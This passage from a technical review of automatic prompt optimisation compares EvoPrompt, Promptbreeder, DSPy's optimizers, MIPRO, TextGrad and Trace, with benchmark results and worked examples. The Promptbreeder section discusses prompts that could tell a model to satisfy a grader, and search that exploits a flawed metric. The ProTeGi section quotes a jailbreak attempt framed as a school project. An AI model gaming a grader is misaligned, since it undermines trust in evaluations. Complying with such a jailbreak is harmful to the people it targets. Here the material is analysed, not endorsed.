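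On seven text-classification tasks run with Alpaca-7b, a small open model, hand-written prompts averaged 71.1%. With GPT-3.5 proposing the prompts, APE averaged 73.8%, the genetic version of EvoPrompt 76.3%, and the differential version 77.1%. On 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks run with GPT-3.5, the differential version beat "Let's think step by step" by an average of 3.5 points. This last result is weaker evidence because it comes from a single run and the examples used to choose the prompts came from the test set.

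The wording of the mutation instructions affected the results. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, the differential version scored 75.6%, but only 69.9% when the proposer could alter any part of the two prompts. This supports searching over mutation instructions, as Promptbreeder does, though here people found the better instruction. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* takes an intermediate approach. It adds a learned choice among prompt-writing techniques to EvoPrompt's operators but keeps the human-written instructions unchanged.

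### Does rewriting the mutation instructions help?

Fernando and colleagues removed parts of Promptbreeder one at a time, using populations of only 10 units and 200 evaluations per run. Removing hypermutation usually lowered fitness, but they measured only how often scores fell below those of the full system, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The most useful component was the variety in the initial task prompts, which exists before any mutation prompt has evolved.

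The paper also tests Promptbreeder on ETHOS with the unhelpful description "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. Without Lamarckian mutation it scored 64.6%, probably because correct solutions were the best clue to what the task was. Without hypermutation or either kind of random initial prompt, it scored 68.7%. Restoring what the paper calls online mutation, apparently hypermutation, raised this only to 70.4%.

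Hypermutation looks better when measured by how often a child prompt outscores its parent. On GSM8K, the version that writes a new mutation prompt from the problem description did so 42% of the time, compared with 23% for the version that revises the old mutation prompt and 12% for direct mutation. But the most successful version ignores the old mutation prompt, so its success comes from new variety rather than accumulated improvement. Luck also inflates all these percentages, since a child no better than its parent can easily score higher on a different batch of 100 questions.

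The best mutation prompt from one GSM8K run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is $H$ with a British spelling. It produced a better task prompt 24% of the time. Three of the other five mutation prompts listed were also close copies of text the designers had supplied. In that run, at least, evolution seems to have mostly selected among human-written instructions.

Later comparisons don't always test hypermutation, even when they use Promptbreeder's name. In Lin and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the mutation step of the "PromptBreeder" baseline picks one of three fixed instructions at random.

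*SePO* provides a more direct test with recent models. It evolves the proposer's own prompt, then uses it to tune task prompts. The proposer was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the executor was DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, visual puzzles, science, programming and Sudoku.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-written task prompts, no tuning | 71.89% |
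| Tuned by a proposer with a hand-written prompt | 74.94% |
| Tuned by a proposer whose prompt had evolved on the same task | 74.09% |
| Tuned by a proposer whose prompt had evolved on four sets of tasks | 76.38% |

Ordinary tuning accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Evolving the proposer's prompt on four sets of tasks added 1.44 points, with the largest improvement on the visual puzzles and almost none on programming or Sudoku. Evolving it only on the target task, which is closer to what Promptbreeder does, gave slightly worse results than not evolving it. This suggests that a proposer's instructions must be evolved on varied tasks to improve.

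The evidence is still thin. *SePO* reports averages over five runs without margins of error, and its best version had an extra round of search that cost about $37. *SePO* did not test whether spending the same amount on additional ordinary tuning would have worked as well. How the search chose which prompts to build on mattered more. The average fell by 3.74 points when the search always continued from the latest prompt instead of drawing on an archive of earlier ones.

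Promptbreeder's hypermutation may also have been weak because the model that rewrites a mutation prompt gets no information about how well that prompt has worked. *Experience-Guided Reflective Co-Evolution of Prompts and Heuristics for Automatic Algorithm Design* (2025) describes a system that provides this information by recording the performance of the problem-solving programs it evolves and giving the record to the model that revises the mutation instructions.

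### What Promptbreeder can change about itself

Fernando and colleagues call Promptbreeder self-referential because it improves prompts and also the way it improves them. During a run it can change its task prompts, mutation prompts and demonstrations, as well as the proposer's temperature. It can't change the following:

- the hypermutation prompt $H$
- the set of operators and the probability of choosing each one
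- the tournament rule
- the fitness function and the training questions
- the order of the two calls to the executor
- the model's weights.

*SePO* criticizes the first of these limits. Promptbreeder adds a level above the task prompts, but a human-written instruction still sits at the top. SePO has no such level because its proposer revises its own prompt. *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods* (Coward et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to numerical training settings. Its highest-level mutation setting mutates itself, which made the results less dependent on the initial settings.

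Even with the top level removed, the system does not revise its own fitness function. SePO scores a revised proposer prompt by how much it raises task accuracy, and the proposer cannot change how accuracy is defined. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Promptbreeder, which invents new ways to mutate prompts but not new ways to evaluate them. If the metric counts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning as a success, better mutation prompts will not fix that and may just help the search find more prompts that benefit from it.

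### Better mutation is not a goal in the task prompt

A better mutation prompt produces useful task prompts more often. It does not give those task prompts a goal, and the executor never receives the fitness scores that decide the tournaments. Fernando and colleagues compare hypermutation to the evolution of evolvability in biology, where a species can evolve to produce more useful variation without any of its members trying to increase their fitness.

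An evolved prompt could still tell the executor to satisfy a grader, and one of the supplied mutation prompts is a question about how to help someone "cheat" on an instruction. None of the best prompts without demonstrations for the eight reasoning tests tells the executor to satisfy a grader.

One evolved prompt for a different task, giving the first letter of a word, does mention a score. It began "A List of Responses in descending order of score", which had accidentally carried over from one of Promptbreeder's own mutation operators. The unit still scored 100%, although neither of its task prompts described the task. Only one of its three demonstrations gave the right answer, but two included an instruction to write the first letter, which may be why the unit worked.

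## How DSPy tunes every step of a pipeline

DSPy can tune a pipeline with any number of modules connected by ordinary Python code, whereas OPRO and Promptbreeder tune prompts for one or two calls in a fixed order. Khattab and colleagues modelled the library on PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks. A DSPy developer assembles modules and lets an optimizer write the prompts, much as a PyTorch developer assembles standard layers and lets a training procedure set the numbers inside them.

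### Signatures, modules and compiling

A signature specifies what a module takes in and what it should produce, but not how to prompt for it. It has input fields, output fields and, optionally, an instruction. The short form is one line, such as `question -> answer`. DSPy builds a prompt from the field names, so `english_document -> french_translation` becomes a request for a translation. The pipeline that searches Wikipedia twice before answering needs two signatures: `context, question -> search_query` for the query module and `context, question -> answer` for the answer module. In both, `context` is the passages found so far.

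A module carries out a signature. The basic type, Predict, stores the signature, a choice of language model and a list of demonstrations, which is empty at first. When the program calls it, Predict puts the demonstrations and the current input into a prompt, sends it to the model and splits the reply into the output fields. Another type, ChainOfThought, adds a reasoning field ahead of the other outputs, so the model works through the problem before it answers. Both types accept any signature, so a developer can add reasoning to a module by replacing the word Predict with ChainOfThought.

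Khattab and colleagues call tuning "compiling". According to DSPy's selection guide, the optimizer returns a tuned copy and leaves the original program unchanged, so the developer can try several optimizers on it. The developer can also put a tuned copy inside a larger program. If a second optimizer then tunes the larger program, it doesn't change the copy.

### Turning successful runs into demonstrations

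A demonstration for the query module needs an example of a good search query, but the training data contains only questions and final answers. BootstrapFewShot takes the missing queries from the pipeline's own successful runs.

1. It runs a teacher program on a training question. The teacher is normally the untuned pipeline itself, but it can be a different pipeline that uses a larger model or already has tuned prompts.
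2. It records what went into and came out of each module. This record is called a trace.
3. The metric scores the final answer. If the score is too low, BootstrapFewShot discards the whole trace.
4. If the score is high enough, BootstrapFewShot splits the trace into its separate module calls. Each call becomes a possible demonstration for the module that made it.
5. It continues with other questions until it has enough demonstrations. By default, it collects up to four per module from traces and adds plain examples from the training data, up to a limit of 16.

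Here is an invented trace for the question "How many people live in the archipelago that includes the parish of Caniçal?"

| Call | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query module, first search | The question | "Caniçal parish" |
| Query module, second search | The question and three passages, one of which places Caniçal on Madeira | "Madeira archipelago population" |
| Answer module | The question and six passages | "About 250,000" |

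If the metric accepts the answer, DSPy can use the second row as an example of a follow-up query for the query module, even though no person wrote that query. It can use the third row to give the answer module an example of picking a figure out of several passages.

This only works if the untuned pipeline gets some training questions right. Khattab and colleagues found that a pipeline that divides the task sensibly usually does. The optimizer can also try the same question several times at a high temperature.

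DSPy applies the metric to the run as a whole, so it treats every step of a successful run as a good one. If the model answers correctly from memory after two failed searches, the useless queries could become demonstrations, unless the metric also checks the retrieved passages. DSPy can also lose good examples, because a run with two excellent queries and a wrong final answer contributes no demonstrations.

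The result also depends on which questions the optimizer tries first, so BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch repeats the process with different random seeds, 16 times by default, and keeps the version with the highest validation score. The demonstrations contain no scores.

### What bootstrapping achieved in 2023

Khattab and colleagues tested three small programs on GSM8K, with 200 training questions and 300 development questions. The first prompts the model for the answer directly, the second prompts it to reason first, and the third generates five attempts and compares them. The table shows percent accuracy on the development questions.

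| Program | Tuning | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| Direct answer | Random question-answer pairs as demonstrations | 33.1 | 4.3 |
| Direct answer | Bootstrapped demonstrations | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Direct answer | Bootstrapped again, with the tuned program as teacher | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| Reasoning first | None | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Reasoning first | Demonstrations with human-written reasoning | 78.6 | 34.3 |
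| Reasoning first | Bootstrapped demonstrations | 80.3 | 43.3 |
| Five attempts compared | None | 65.0 | 36.7 |
| Five attempts compared | Bootstrapped demonstrations | 83.0 | 44.3 |

Reasoning written by the models worked at least as well in demonstrations as reasoning written by people. The optimizer used the development questions to choose between sets of demonstrations, which could have inflated its scores on those questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy with model-written reasoning fell from 80.3% on the development questions to 72.9% on the separate test questions. But its accuracy with human-written reasoning also fell, from 78.6% to 72.4%, so most of the drop probably came from harder test questions.

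The results on HotpotQA are more informative about multi-step pipelines because they include how often the pipeline retrieved both of the Wikipedia passages it needed. With Llama 2 13B, replacing ordinary question-answer demonstrations with bootstrapped ones raised the share of correct answers on the test set from 31.3% to 36.4% and successful retrieval from 30.8% to 43.5%. With GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 31.2% to 39.6% and successful retrieval from 40.8% to 43.8%. The query module therefore improved, especially with Llama 2, the weaker model, even though the training data contained no example queries.

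### Which module deserves the credit?

A successful run supplies every module with a demonstration but not with instructions, so the optimizer needs a proposer to write them. It must then work out which of the new instructions helped, which is called the credit-assignment problem. If it rewrites the instructions of both modules and the score rises by 5 points, the query module's new instructions may have added 8 points while the answer module's cut 3. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to deal with this problem.

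The most direct approach is to change one module at a time. Apart from noise, any change in the score is then due to that module. But this approach can miss improvements that depend on each other. For example, better passages may not raise the score until the answer module has been tuned to use them. In preliminary tests, this approach was no more effective than the alternatives and took much longer.

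Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also extended OPRO to pipelines. Their Module-Level OPRO keeps a separate list of instructions for each module and labels each instruction with the score of the whole pipeline. It uses that score to judge every instruction in the run, so a bad query instruction gets a high score if it runs alongside a good answer instruction.

TextGrad and GEPA assign credit with written feedback. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' main optimizer, MIPRO, does it with statistics.

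### How MIPRO searches

MIPRO separates writing the candidates from choosing between them. It first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module. It then asks the proposer for several instructions per module, with background material that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call grounding. In MIPROv2, the current version, this material has four parts, according to DSPy's reference page:

- a summary of the training data, which a language model writes
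- a summary of the program's code and of the module that needs the instruction
- the bootstrapped demonstrations for that module
- a random tip, such as "be creative" or "be concise".

MIPROv2 collects all the instructions before it tests any combination of them, and the background material for its proposer doesn't include scores, which are central to OPRO's meta-prompt. MIPROv2 instead passes its scores to a surrogate model, a simple statistical model that predicts how well an untested combination of instructions and demonstrations will do.

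Suppose each of the two modules has 10 candidate instructions and 10 candidate sets of demonstrations. Each module then has 100 possible prompts, and the pipeline has 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations. Testing all of them on 50 validation examples would take 500,000 rollouts. With $m$ modules and $N$ candidates of each kind, the number of combinations is $N^{2m}$, so a pipeline with four such modules would have 100 million.

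However, the two-module case has only 40 separate candidates, and each trial gives information about four of them. These four invented trials, each testing a combination on 35 questions, show how an optimizer can use that information.

| Trial | Query instruction | Query demonstrations | Answer instruction | Answer demonstrations | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. 3 | Set 7 | No. 1 | Set 2 | 40% |
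| 2 | No. 8 | Set 7 | No. 1 | Set 5 | 57% |
| 3 | No. 3 | Set 2 | No. 6 | Set 5 | 43% |
| 4 | No. 8 | Set 4 | No. 6 | Set 2 | 60% |

Query instruction 8 was in both good trials, and query instruction 3 was in both bad ones. Each answer instruction appeared in one good trial and one bad trial, so the answer instructions probably made less difference. The next trial should use query instruction 8 again and combine it with other candidates. Four trials are weak evidence, though. If a pipeline's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8.5 points.

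MIPRO's surrogate is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a standard tool for tuning the settings of machine-learning programs. It divides past trials into a better group and a worse group. If $\ell(c)$ is the estimated probability of finding combination $c$ in the better group and $g(c)$ is the same for the worse group, the estimator favours combinations for which

$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

is high. The version in MIPRO estimates these probabilities for the candidates jointly. It can therefore learn that a certain query instruction works well only with a certain answer instruction, which changing one module at a time could miss.

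Each trial uses a random minibatch of examples, 35 by default in MIPROv2. At regular intervals, by default every five trials, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set. At the end it returns the combination with the best full score. (The original MIPRO did its scoring on the training set.) In the two-module case, 30 trials would take

$$30 \times 35 + 6 \times 50 = 1{,}350$$

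rollouts, plus those needed to make the demonstrations. That is about 0.3% of the exhaustive search. Nearly all of the saving here comes from testing few combinations, since a minibatch of 35 isn't much smaller than a validation set of 50. With 300 validation examples, the minibatches would matter much more.

The search tests at most 30 of the 10,000 combinations, so it will probably not find the best one. It also can't improve the candidates themselves. If none of the 10 query instructions includes advice to look for what the passages lack, the surrogate can't add it. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a variant called MIPRO++, which uses the surrogate to learn how to ask for instructions, including which background material and which tip to give the proposer.

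### The 2024 experiments

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested their optimizers on seven tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer in most experiments and Llama 3 8B as the executor. The table gives average test scores over five runs, as percentages. "Demonstrations only" means bootstrapping with random search.

| Task | Modules | Untuned | Instructions only (MIPRO) | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
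| HotpotQA | 2 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 2 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 4 | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe, logic with nested negation | 1 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Iris, classifying flowers | 1 | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelled prompt | 1 | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 2 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

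Tuning both instructions and demonstrations gave the highest average score on five of the seven tasks, although its lead on ordinary HotpotQA was not statistically significant. Demonstrations helped more than MIPRO's instructions on every task except HotpotQA with format rules, where the accepted form of the answer depends on whether it is a person, a date, a place and so on. A few demonstrations can't cover all the rules that an instruction can state. On that task, however, the optimizer started from a hand-written instruction that already contained the rules. The heart disease prompt started without diagnostic criteria, and tuning the instructions did not add them.

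The Iris prompt accidentally asked for "versicolour" when the correct label was "versicolor", and the instruction optimizer helped correct the mistake. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues kept the misspelled prompt as a test because real prompts contain errors like this.

These results support tuning instructions and demonstrations together, but they are much weaker evidence that the surrogate solves credit assignment, because MIPRO also tuned more kinds of text than the methods it beat. When the surrogate replaced random search for choosing demonstrations only, the score rose from 45.8% to 46.2% on HotpotQA and from 37.2% to 37.6% on HoVer, and neither gain was significant. The gain was clearer on ScoNe, from 75.4% to 77.4%, but that program has only one module, so it doesn't test credit assignment between modules.

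The comparison for instructions is similar. Module-Level OPRO, which credits every module with the whole score, reached 39.0% on HotpotQA and 32.5% on HoVer, while MIPRO reached 36.8% and 33.1% when it tuned only instructions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues caution that the ranking could change with much smaller or larger budgets.

Grounding had a larger effect. Without it, Module-Level OPRO scored 36.0% on HotpotQA and 25.7% on HoVer, about the same as the untuned programs, even though its proposer still received the earlier scores and some examples. But on ScoNe, grounding lowered the score from 76.1% to 73.5%. MIPRO++ recovered most of that loss by learning a better way to prompt the proposer.

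### Tuning prompts and weights together

DSPy can also fine-tune a model on the traces that supply demonstrations. Khattab and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on traces from a Llama 2 13B pipeline. The small model answered 39.3% of HotpotQA development questions correctly, compared with 36.9% for GPT-3.5 in the same pipeline with ordinary demonstrations.

In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) instead had a model learn from its own traces. Their optimizer, BetterTogether, alternates between optimizing prompts and fine-tuning weights.

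1. It tunes the demonstrations by bootstrapping with random search.
2. It runs the tuned pipeline on all the training questions and keeps the successful traces.
3. It replaces the tuned prompts in those traces with the original short ones and fine-tunes the model on the result. The weights therefore have to learn behaviour that the demonstrations had produced.
4. It tunes the demonstrations again, this time for the new weights.

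Better prompts in the first step give the model more successful runs to learn from. Soylu and colleagues also tried shorter sequences on three tasks with three models. These are the test results for HotpotQA, averaged over three runs.

| Tuning | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Prompts | 33.8% | 33.3% | 46.9% |
| Weights | 22.9% | 12.2% | 34.8% |
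| Prompts, then weights | 36.3% | 32.7% | 42.8% |
| Weights, then prompts | 33.0% | 34.2% | 43.6% |
| Prompts, weights, prompts | 37.6% | 34.8% | 46.7% |

Across all three tasks, a sequence that tuned both prompts and model weights was best in seven of nine cases. In five of those seven, it beat the best prompt-only result by less than 2 points. No single order of tuning was consistently best. The largest lead, 7.4 points, was on Iris, whose test set has only 50 flowers.

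Tuning the weights alone helped much less than tuning the prompts, probably in part because an untuned pipeline produces few correct runs to train on. Llama 2 got none of the Iris test questions right before tuning and produced too few correct training runs to fine-tune on. A second round of fine-tuning on GSM8K even lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 75.1% to 44.1%.

The library's current version of BetterTogether guards against this by scoring the pipeline on validation data after every step and returning the best version, according to DSPy's reference page. It can therefore reject a harmful round of fine-tuning. It also accepts any sequence of the library's optimizers, such as GEPA followed by fine-tuning. The page cites a case study by the software company Databricks in which that combination did better than either part alone. But the selection guide says the extra gain from fine-tuning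 after GEPA or MIPROv2 is usually small and sometimes negative, and recommends trying fine-tuning last.

### The library in 2026

The selection guide lists about a dozen optimizers. These are the main ones, grouped by what they tune.

| What it tunes | Optimizer | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | LabeledFewShot | Picks training examples at random and makes no model calls |
| Demonstrations | BootstrapFewShot, with or without random search | Uses traces that pass the metric |
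| Demonstrations | KNNFewShot | Finds the training examples most similar to each new input while the pipeline is in use |
| Instructions | COPRO | Proposes 10 instructions per module, keeps the best and repeats, for three rounds by default |
| Instructions | GEPA | Revises instructions in response to written feedback |
| Both | MIPROv2 | Searches combinations with a surrogate model |
| Both | SIMBA | Finds the worst results in a minibatch and adds a rule or a demonstration to address them |
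| Both | InferRules | Bootstraps demonstrations and asks a model to extract general rules from them |
| Weights | BootstrapFinetune | Trains the model on successful traces |

DSPy added GEPA in version 3.0.0, according to its release notes. Version 3.1.3 appeared on 5 February 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages. The DSPy notes for a later beta, 3.3.0b1, list an experimental module for agents that use tools, a new interface between DSPy and language models, and an update to GEPA, but no new optimizer.

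Developers use DSPy to get good results from small, cheap models. The programmer Simon Willison describes how a developer at Overture Maps, a project that merges databases of places, needed to decide whether two entries, such as "Restaurant Los Arcos" and "Los Arcos Taqueria" at the same address, refer to the same place. He used MIPROv2 with GPT-4.1 to write a prompt for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that runs locally. The score rose from 60.7% to 82%.

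DSPy leaves the choice of optimizer to the developer. The selection guide warns that demonstrations tend to overfit, while instructions tend to carry over to new inputs. The 2024 experiments don't show this difference. On HotpotQA, test scores were lower than training scores by 2.8 points with tuned demonstrations and by 3.4 points with MIPRO's tuned instructions. But those experiments used 500 training examples and test questions of the same kind. The guide's warning is mainly about small training sets and inputs unlike the training examples, so these results don't necessarily contradict it.

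A more elaborate search doesn't always work better. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) compared MIPROv2 to bootstrapping with random search on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-7B and three runs of each. Random search averaged 85.6% and MIPROv2 84.8%, too close to tell which is better. After a second round of prompt tuning, random search averaged 86.1% and MIPROv2 82.8%. When the model had been fine-tuned first, the averages were 87.2% and 83.1%. GSM8K needs only one module and has no unusual format rules, so MIPROv2 has little opportunity to benefit from better instructions or from dividing credit between modules.

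## How TextGrad passes written criticism back through a pipeline

TextGrad can start from a single run, whereas MIPRO needs many scored runs to work out which module's prompt is helping. TextGrad asks a language model what is wrong with the final answer, then with each piece of text that led to it, working back to the prompts. The method is modelled on backpropagation, which trains neural networks by calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. Researchers disagree about how closely the two methods correspond.

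### ProTeGi and the first textual "gradients"

In neural network training, the loss is a number that measures error. Its gradient gives, for each weight, a number that shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "gradient" for a language model's written criticism of a prompt. The paper's optimizer, ProTeGi, tunes one prompt for a classification task.

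1. ProTeGi runs the prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors.
2. It shows the proposer four errors at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. Each reason is a "gradient".
3. For each reason, the proposer rewrites the prompt to fix the problem. This stands in for subtracting the gradient from the weights.
4. The proposer also paraphrases each new prompt twice, for variety.
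5. ProTeGi scores a sample of the new prompts, spending more of its budget on the promising ones, and keeps the best four for the next round.

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 Turbo on detecting hate speech, false political statements, Arabic sarcasm and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. On average, it improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% and on APE, which rewords prompts without criticizing them, by 3.9%. The second figure better measures what criticism adds, because both methods generated the same number of candidates. In a repeat with 12 runs and a smaller scoring budget, ProTeGi beat rewording by 5 points on jailbreaks and by 1 or 2 points on the other tasks.

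Some of the criticism was misleading. One prompt for detecting jailbreaks missed a request for a list of child grooming techniques "for my school project". The proposer's criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. The rewritten prompt asked whether a message was about child grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi relies on scoring to remove such prompts.

### One wrong answer, traced back

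*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended ProTeGi's approach of criticizing a single prompt to systems with many steps. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025). TextGrad treats a system as a computation graph, in which each piece of text is a variable and each link shows which text was used to produce another. The developer marks the variables to tune and supplies a loss, which can be text, such as a language model's assessment of the answer.

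Suppose the two-module pipeline gets the earlier question about Caniçal's archipelago wrong. The first search still finds that Caniçal is on Madeira, but the query module then searches for "population of the archipelago that includes Caniçal", which returns more pages about the parish. The answer module outputs "About 4,000", but the reference answer is about 250,000. TextGrad would work backwards from the wrong answer.

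| Step | Text under review | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final answer | "This is the population of the parish, but the question asks about the archipelago." |
| 2 | Passages from the second search | "These cover only Caniçal. A page about Madeira would have had the right figure." |
| 3 | Second query | "This repeats the question. It should name Madeira, which the first search had found." |
| 4 | Query module's prompt | "Tell the model to search for names in the earlier passages instead of repeating the question." |

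In the update step, a language model receives the query module's prompt and the last criticism, and writes a new version of the prompt. The pipeline used this prompt for both searches, so TextGrad also collects criticism of it from the first search. The answer module's prompt gets criticism too, perhaps advice to check that a figure refers to the right place.

In general, the feedback for a variable $v$ is

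$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \in \text{successors}(v)} \nabla_f\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right).$$

The left side is a set of written comments, although the symbols come from calculus. The successors of $v$ are the texts that the system produced directly from it. For a language-model call, $\nabla_f$ is a request for the model to suggest improvements to the input, given that input, the output and the criticism of the output. The union sign means TextGrad collects the comments from every place where the system used $v$. Generating these comments takes at most one extra model call per link in the graph.

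Credit assignment therefore depends on the model's judgment at every step. If the feedback in step 2 had attributed the error to the answer module misreading a good passage, the useful advice would never have reached the query prompt. Step 3 is also harder than it looks because a search engine uses the query to retrieve the passages. TextGrad allows a separate feedback function for each kind of component, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test retrieval in their 2024 experiments and listed it among the features they hoped to add.

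### Tuning a prompt or revising a solution

TextGrad can tune a prompt offline, over many training questions. It can also revise a single problem's solution, such as a program or a molecule. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this instance optimization. It happens at inference time and doesn't produce a prompt for the next problem.

The table shows results from the 2024 paper, in percent. GPT-4o wrote all the criticism, as well as the programs and science answers. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out the tasks for which TextGrad tuned the prompts.

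| Test | Text that TextGrad revised | Without revision | Rival method | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Prompt | 77.8 | 84.9 (DSPy) | 91.9 |
| Word sorting | Prompt | 76.7 | 79.8 (DSPy) | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | Prompt | 72.9 | 81.1 (DSPy) | 81.1 |
| LeetCode Hard, programming | Program | 23 | 31 (Reflexion) | 36 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | Answer | 51.0 | | 55.0 |
| MMLU, machine learning | Answer | 85.7 | | 88.4 |
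| MMLU, college physics | Answer | 91.2 | | 95.1 |

In the prompt experiments, TextGrad made 12 updates, each based on three training questions, and kept a new prompt only if it did better on validation data. DSPy used bootstrapped demonstrations with random search. TextGrad's 7-point lead on object counting is a difference of seven questions on a 100-question test. On GSM8K, combining TextGrad's instructions with DSPy's demonstrations scored 82.1%, slightly higher than either alone.

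In the programming experiment, GPT-4o read the program and the results of some local tests and explained each failure. Its instructions included a warning that harder tests would follow, so passing the local ones was not enough. LeetCode, a website of practice problems for programmers, then ran the final program on tests withheld from the optimizer. Reflexion, an earlier method, also has a model reflect on failed tests. Both methods had five rounds, but only Reflexion had a demonstration. Because there was only one program to revise, there was little graph to trace back through, so TextGrad's 5-point lead is better evidence about how it requests and uses criticism than about backpropagation.

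For the science questions, GPT-4o wrote criticism of its own answer without access to the correct one. It revised the answer three times, and a majority vote over all the versions decided the final choice. The baseline used only one answer, and voting over several often improves accuracy by itself, so the 4-point gain on GPQA may not be entirely due to the criticism.

In the molecule experiment, TextGrad started from small chemical fragments, written as text, and revised them for 10 rounds. After each round, one program estimated how strongly the molecule would bind to a target protein, and another estimated how much it resembled a typical drug. These aims conflict, since larger molecules tend to get better binding scores but are less drug-like. Both scores improved for all 58 target proteins. For the 29 targets that have approved drugs, TextGrad's molecules had binding scores similar to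 those of the drugs and higher drug-likeness scores. But approved drugs had to meet many requirements that neither score measures, and nobody made or tested the new molecules.

In the radiotherapy experiment, the tunable text was a list of importance weights for dosing the tumour and for sparing the bladder, rectum and other tissue. A numerical program turned the weights into a treatment plan, and GPT-4o compared the plan with the clinical goals. If radiation spilled outside the target area, the criticism suggested a higher weight for the target. When that left the bladder and rectum less protected, the next criticism suggested raising their weights slightly. For five prostate cancer patients, the final plans gave the target a higher average dose, and healthy organs lower average doses, than the plans doctors had used. These results come from computer simulations on a very small sample.

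In each 2024 experiment, TextGrad revised one piece of text at a time. The experiments show that written criticism can improve many kinds of text, but they don't test how well TextGrad attributes errors to the prompts of different modules.

### Trace shows the proposer the whole run

*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) describes Trace, a library developed at about the same time as TextGrad. Trace also records a run as a graph, but it passes back the relevant part of the graph instead of a chain of comments. Its optimizer, OptoPrime, sends this to the proposer as a report that looks like a short program, with feedback on the final output. The proposer suggests changes in one call to all the tunable parts, which can include code and numerical settings as well as prompts.

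Cheng and colleagues give a small numerical example. The only tunable value is $x = -1$. The report lists these steps:

- $a = 2$, the result of a "negative scaling" of $x$
- $y = a + 1 = 3$
- $z = a \times y = 6$.

The feedback is "Output should be larger." The proposer can infer from the steps that lowering $x$ will raise $a$ and therefore $z$. Without the steps, it would have to guess which way to move $x$.

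Cheng and colleagues tested whether the graph helps by running OptoPrime with and without it. On 30 random numerical problems, OptoPrime matched Adam, a standard optimizer that uses real gradients, but struggled when the graph was hidden. Hiding the graph also made OptoPrime much less successful and less stable at writing code to control a simulated robot arm. These results are direct evidence that the record of intermediate steps is useful, at least when the steps depend on each other in complicated ways.

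On BIG-Bench Hard, a DSPy program that reasoned before answering scored 78.6% when tuned with OptoPrime and 71.6% with DSPy's COPRO optimizer. COPRO changed only the prompt, while OptoPrime could also rewrite the code that built the prompt and extracted the answer. Since the metric required the right format, some of the 7-point difference may come from better extraction code.

Cheng and colleagues also reran some of TextGrad's experiments with its published code. OptoPrime and TextGrad were mostly similar in accuracy, although OptoPrime scored 59.6% on GPQA and TextGrad 53.2%. On object counting, OptoPrime took 56 minutes and TextGrad took 143, mainly because TextGrad makes a separate call for each link. The rerun did not exactly reproduce TextGrad's original figures. For example, TextGrad scored 72.0% on word sorting instead of 79.8%, though with a different version of GPT-3.5.

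A single call works only if the whole report fits into one prompt that the model can still follow. Cheng and colleagues expected OptoPrime to have trouble with graphs of thousands of steps.

### Does criticism behave like a gradient?

A numerical gradient has a definite relation to the loss. If $L$ is a smooth loss function, $\theta$ the weights and $\alpha$ a small step size, then

$$L(\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)) \approx L(\theta) - \alpha \lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

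The last term subtracts a positive amount unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step lowers the loss. Written criticism doesn't guarantee improvement, because a language model can misdiagnose an error and an edit can fail to carry out good advice. Nor can an optimizer reliably take a small step, since OPRO's experiments showed that a slight rewording can change accuracy by 20 points. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to define step size rigorously for text.

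Neural networks usually train on noisy gradients estimated from small batches of examples, so individual steps can also go wrong. That noise tends to cancel out over many steps, but a language model may repeat the same mistaken criticism every time.

In backpropagation, the gradient for a variable has a fixed size, however long the calculation that follows. But Cheng and colleagues prove that, for computation graphs in general, the feedback needed to determine an improvement may grow in proportion to the number of steps. A short comment can therefore leave out information needed to improve an earlier module.

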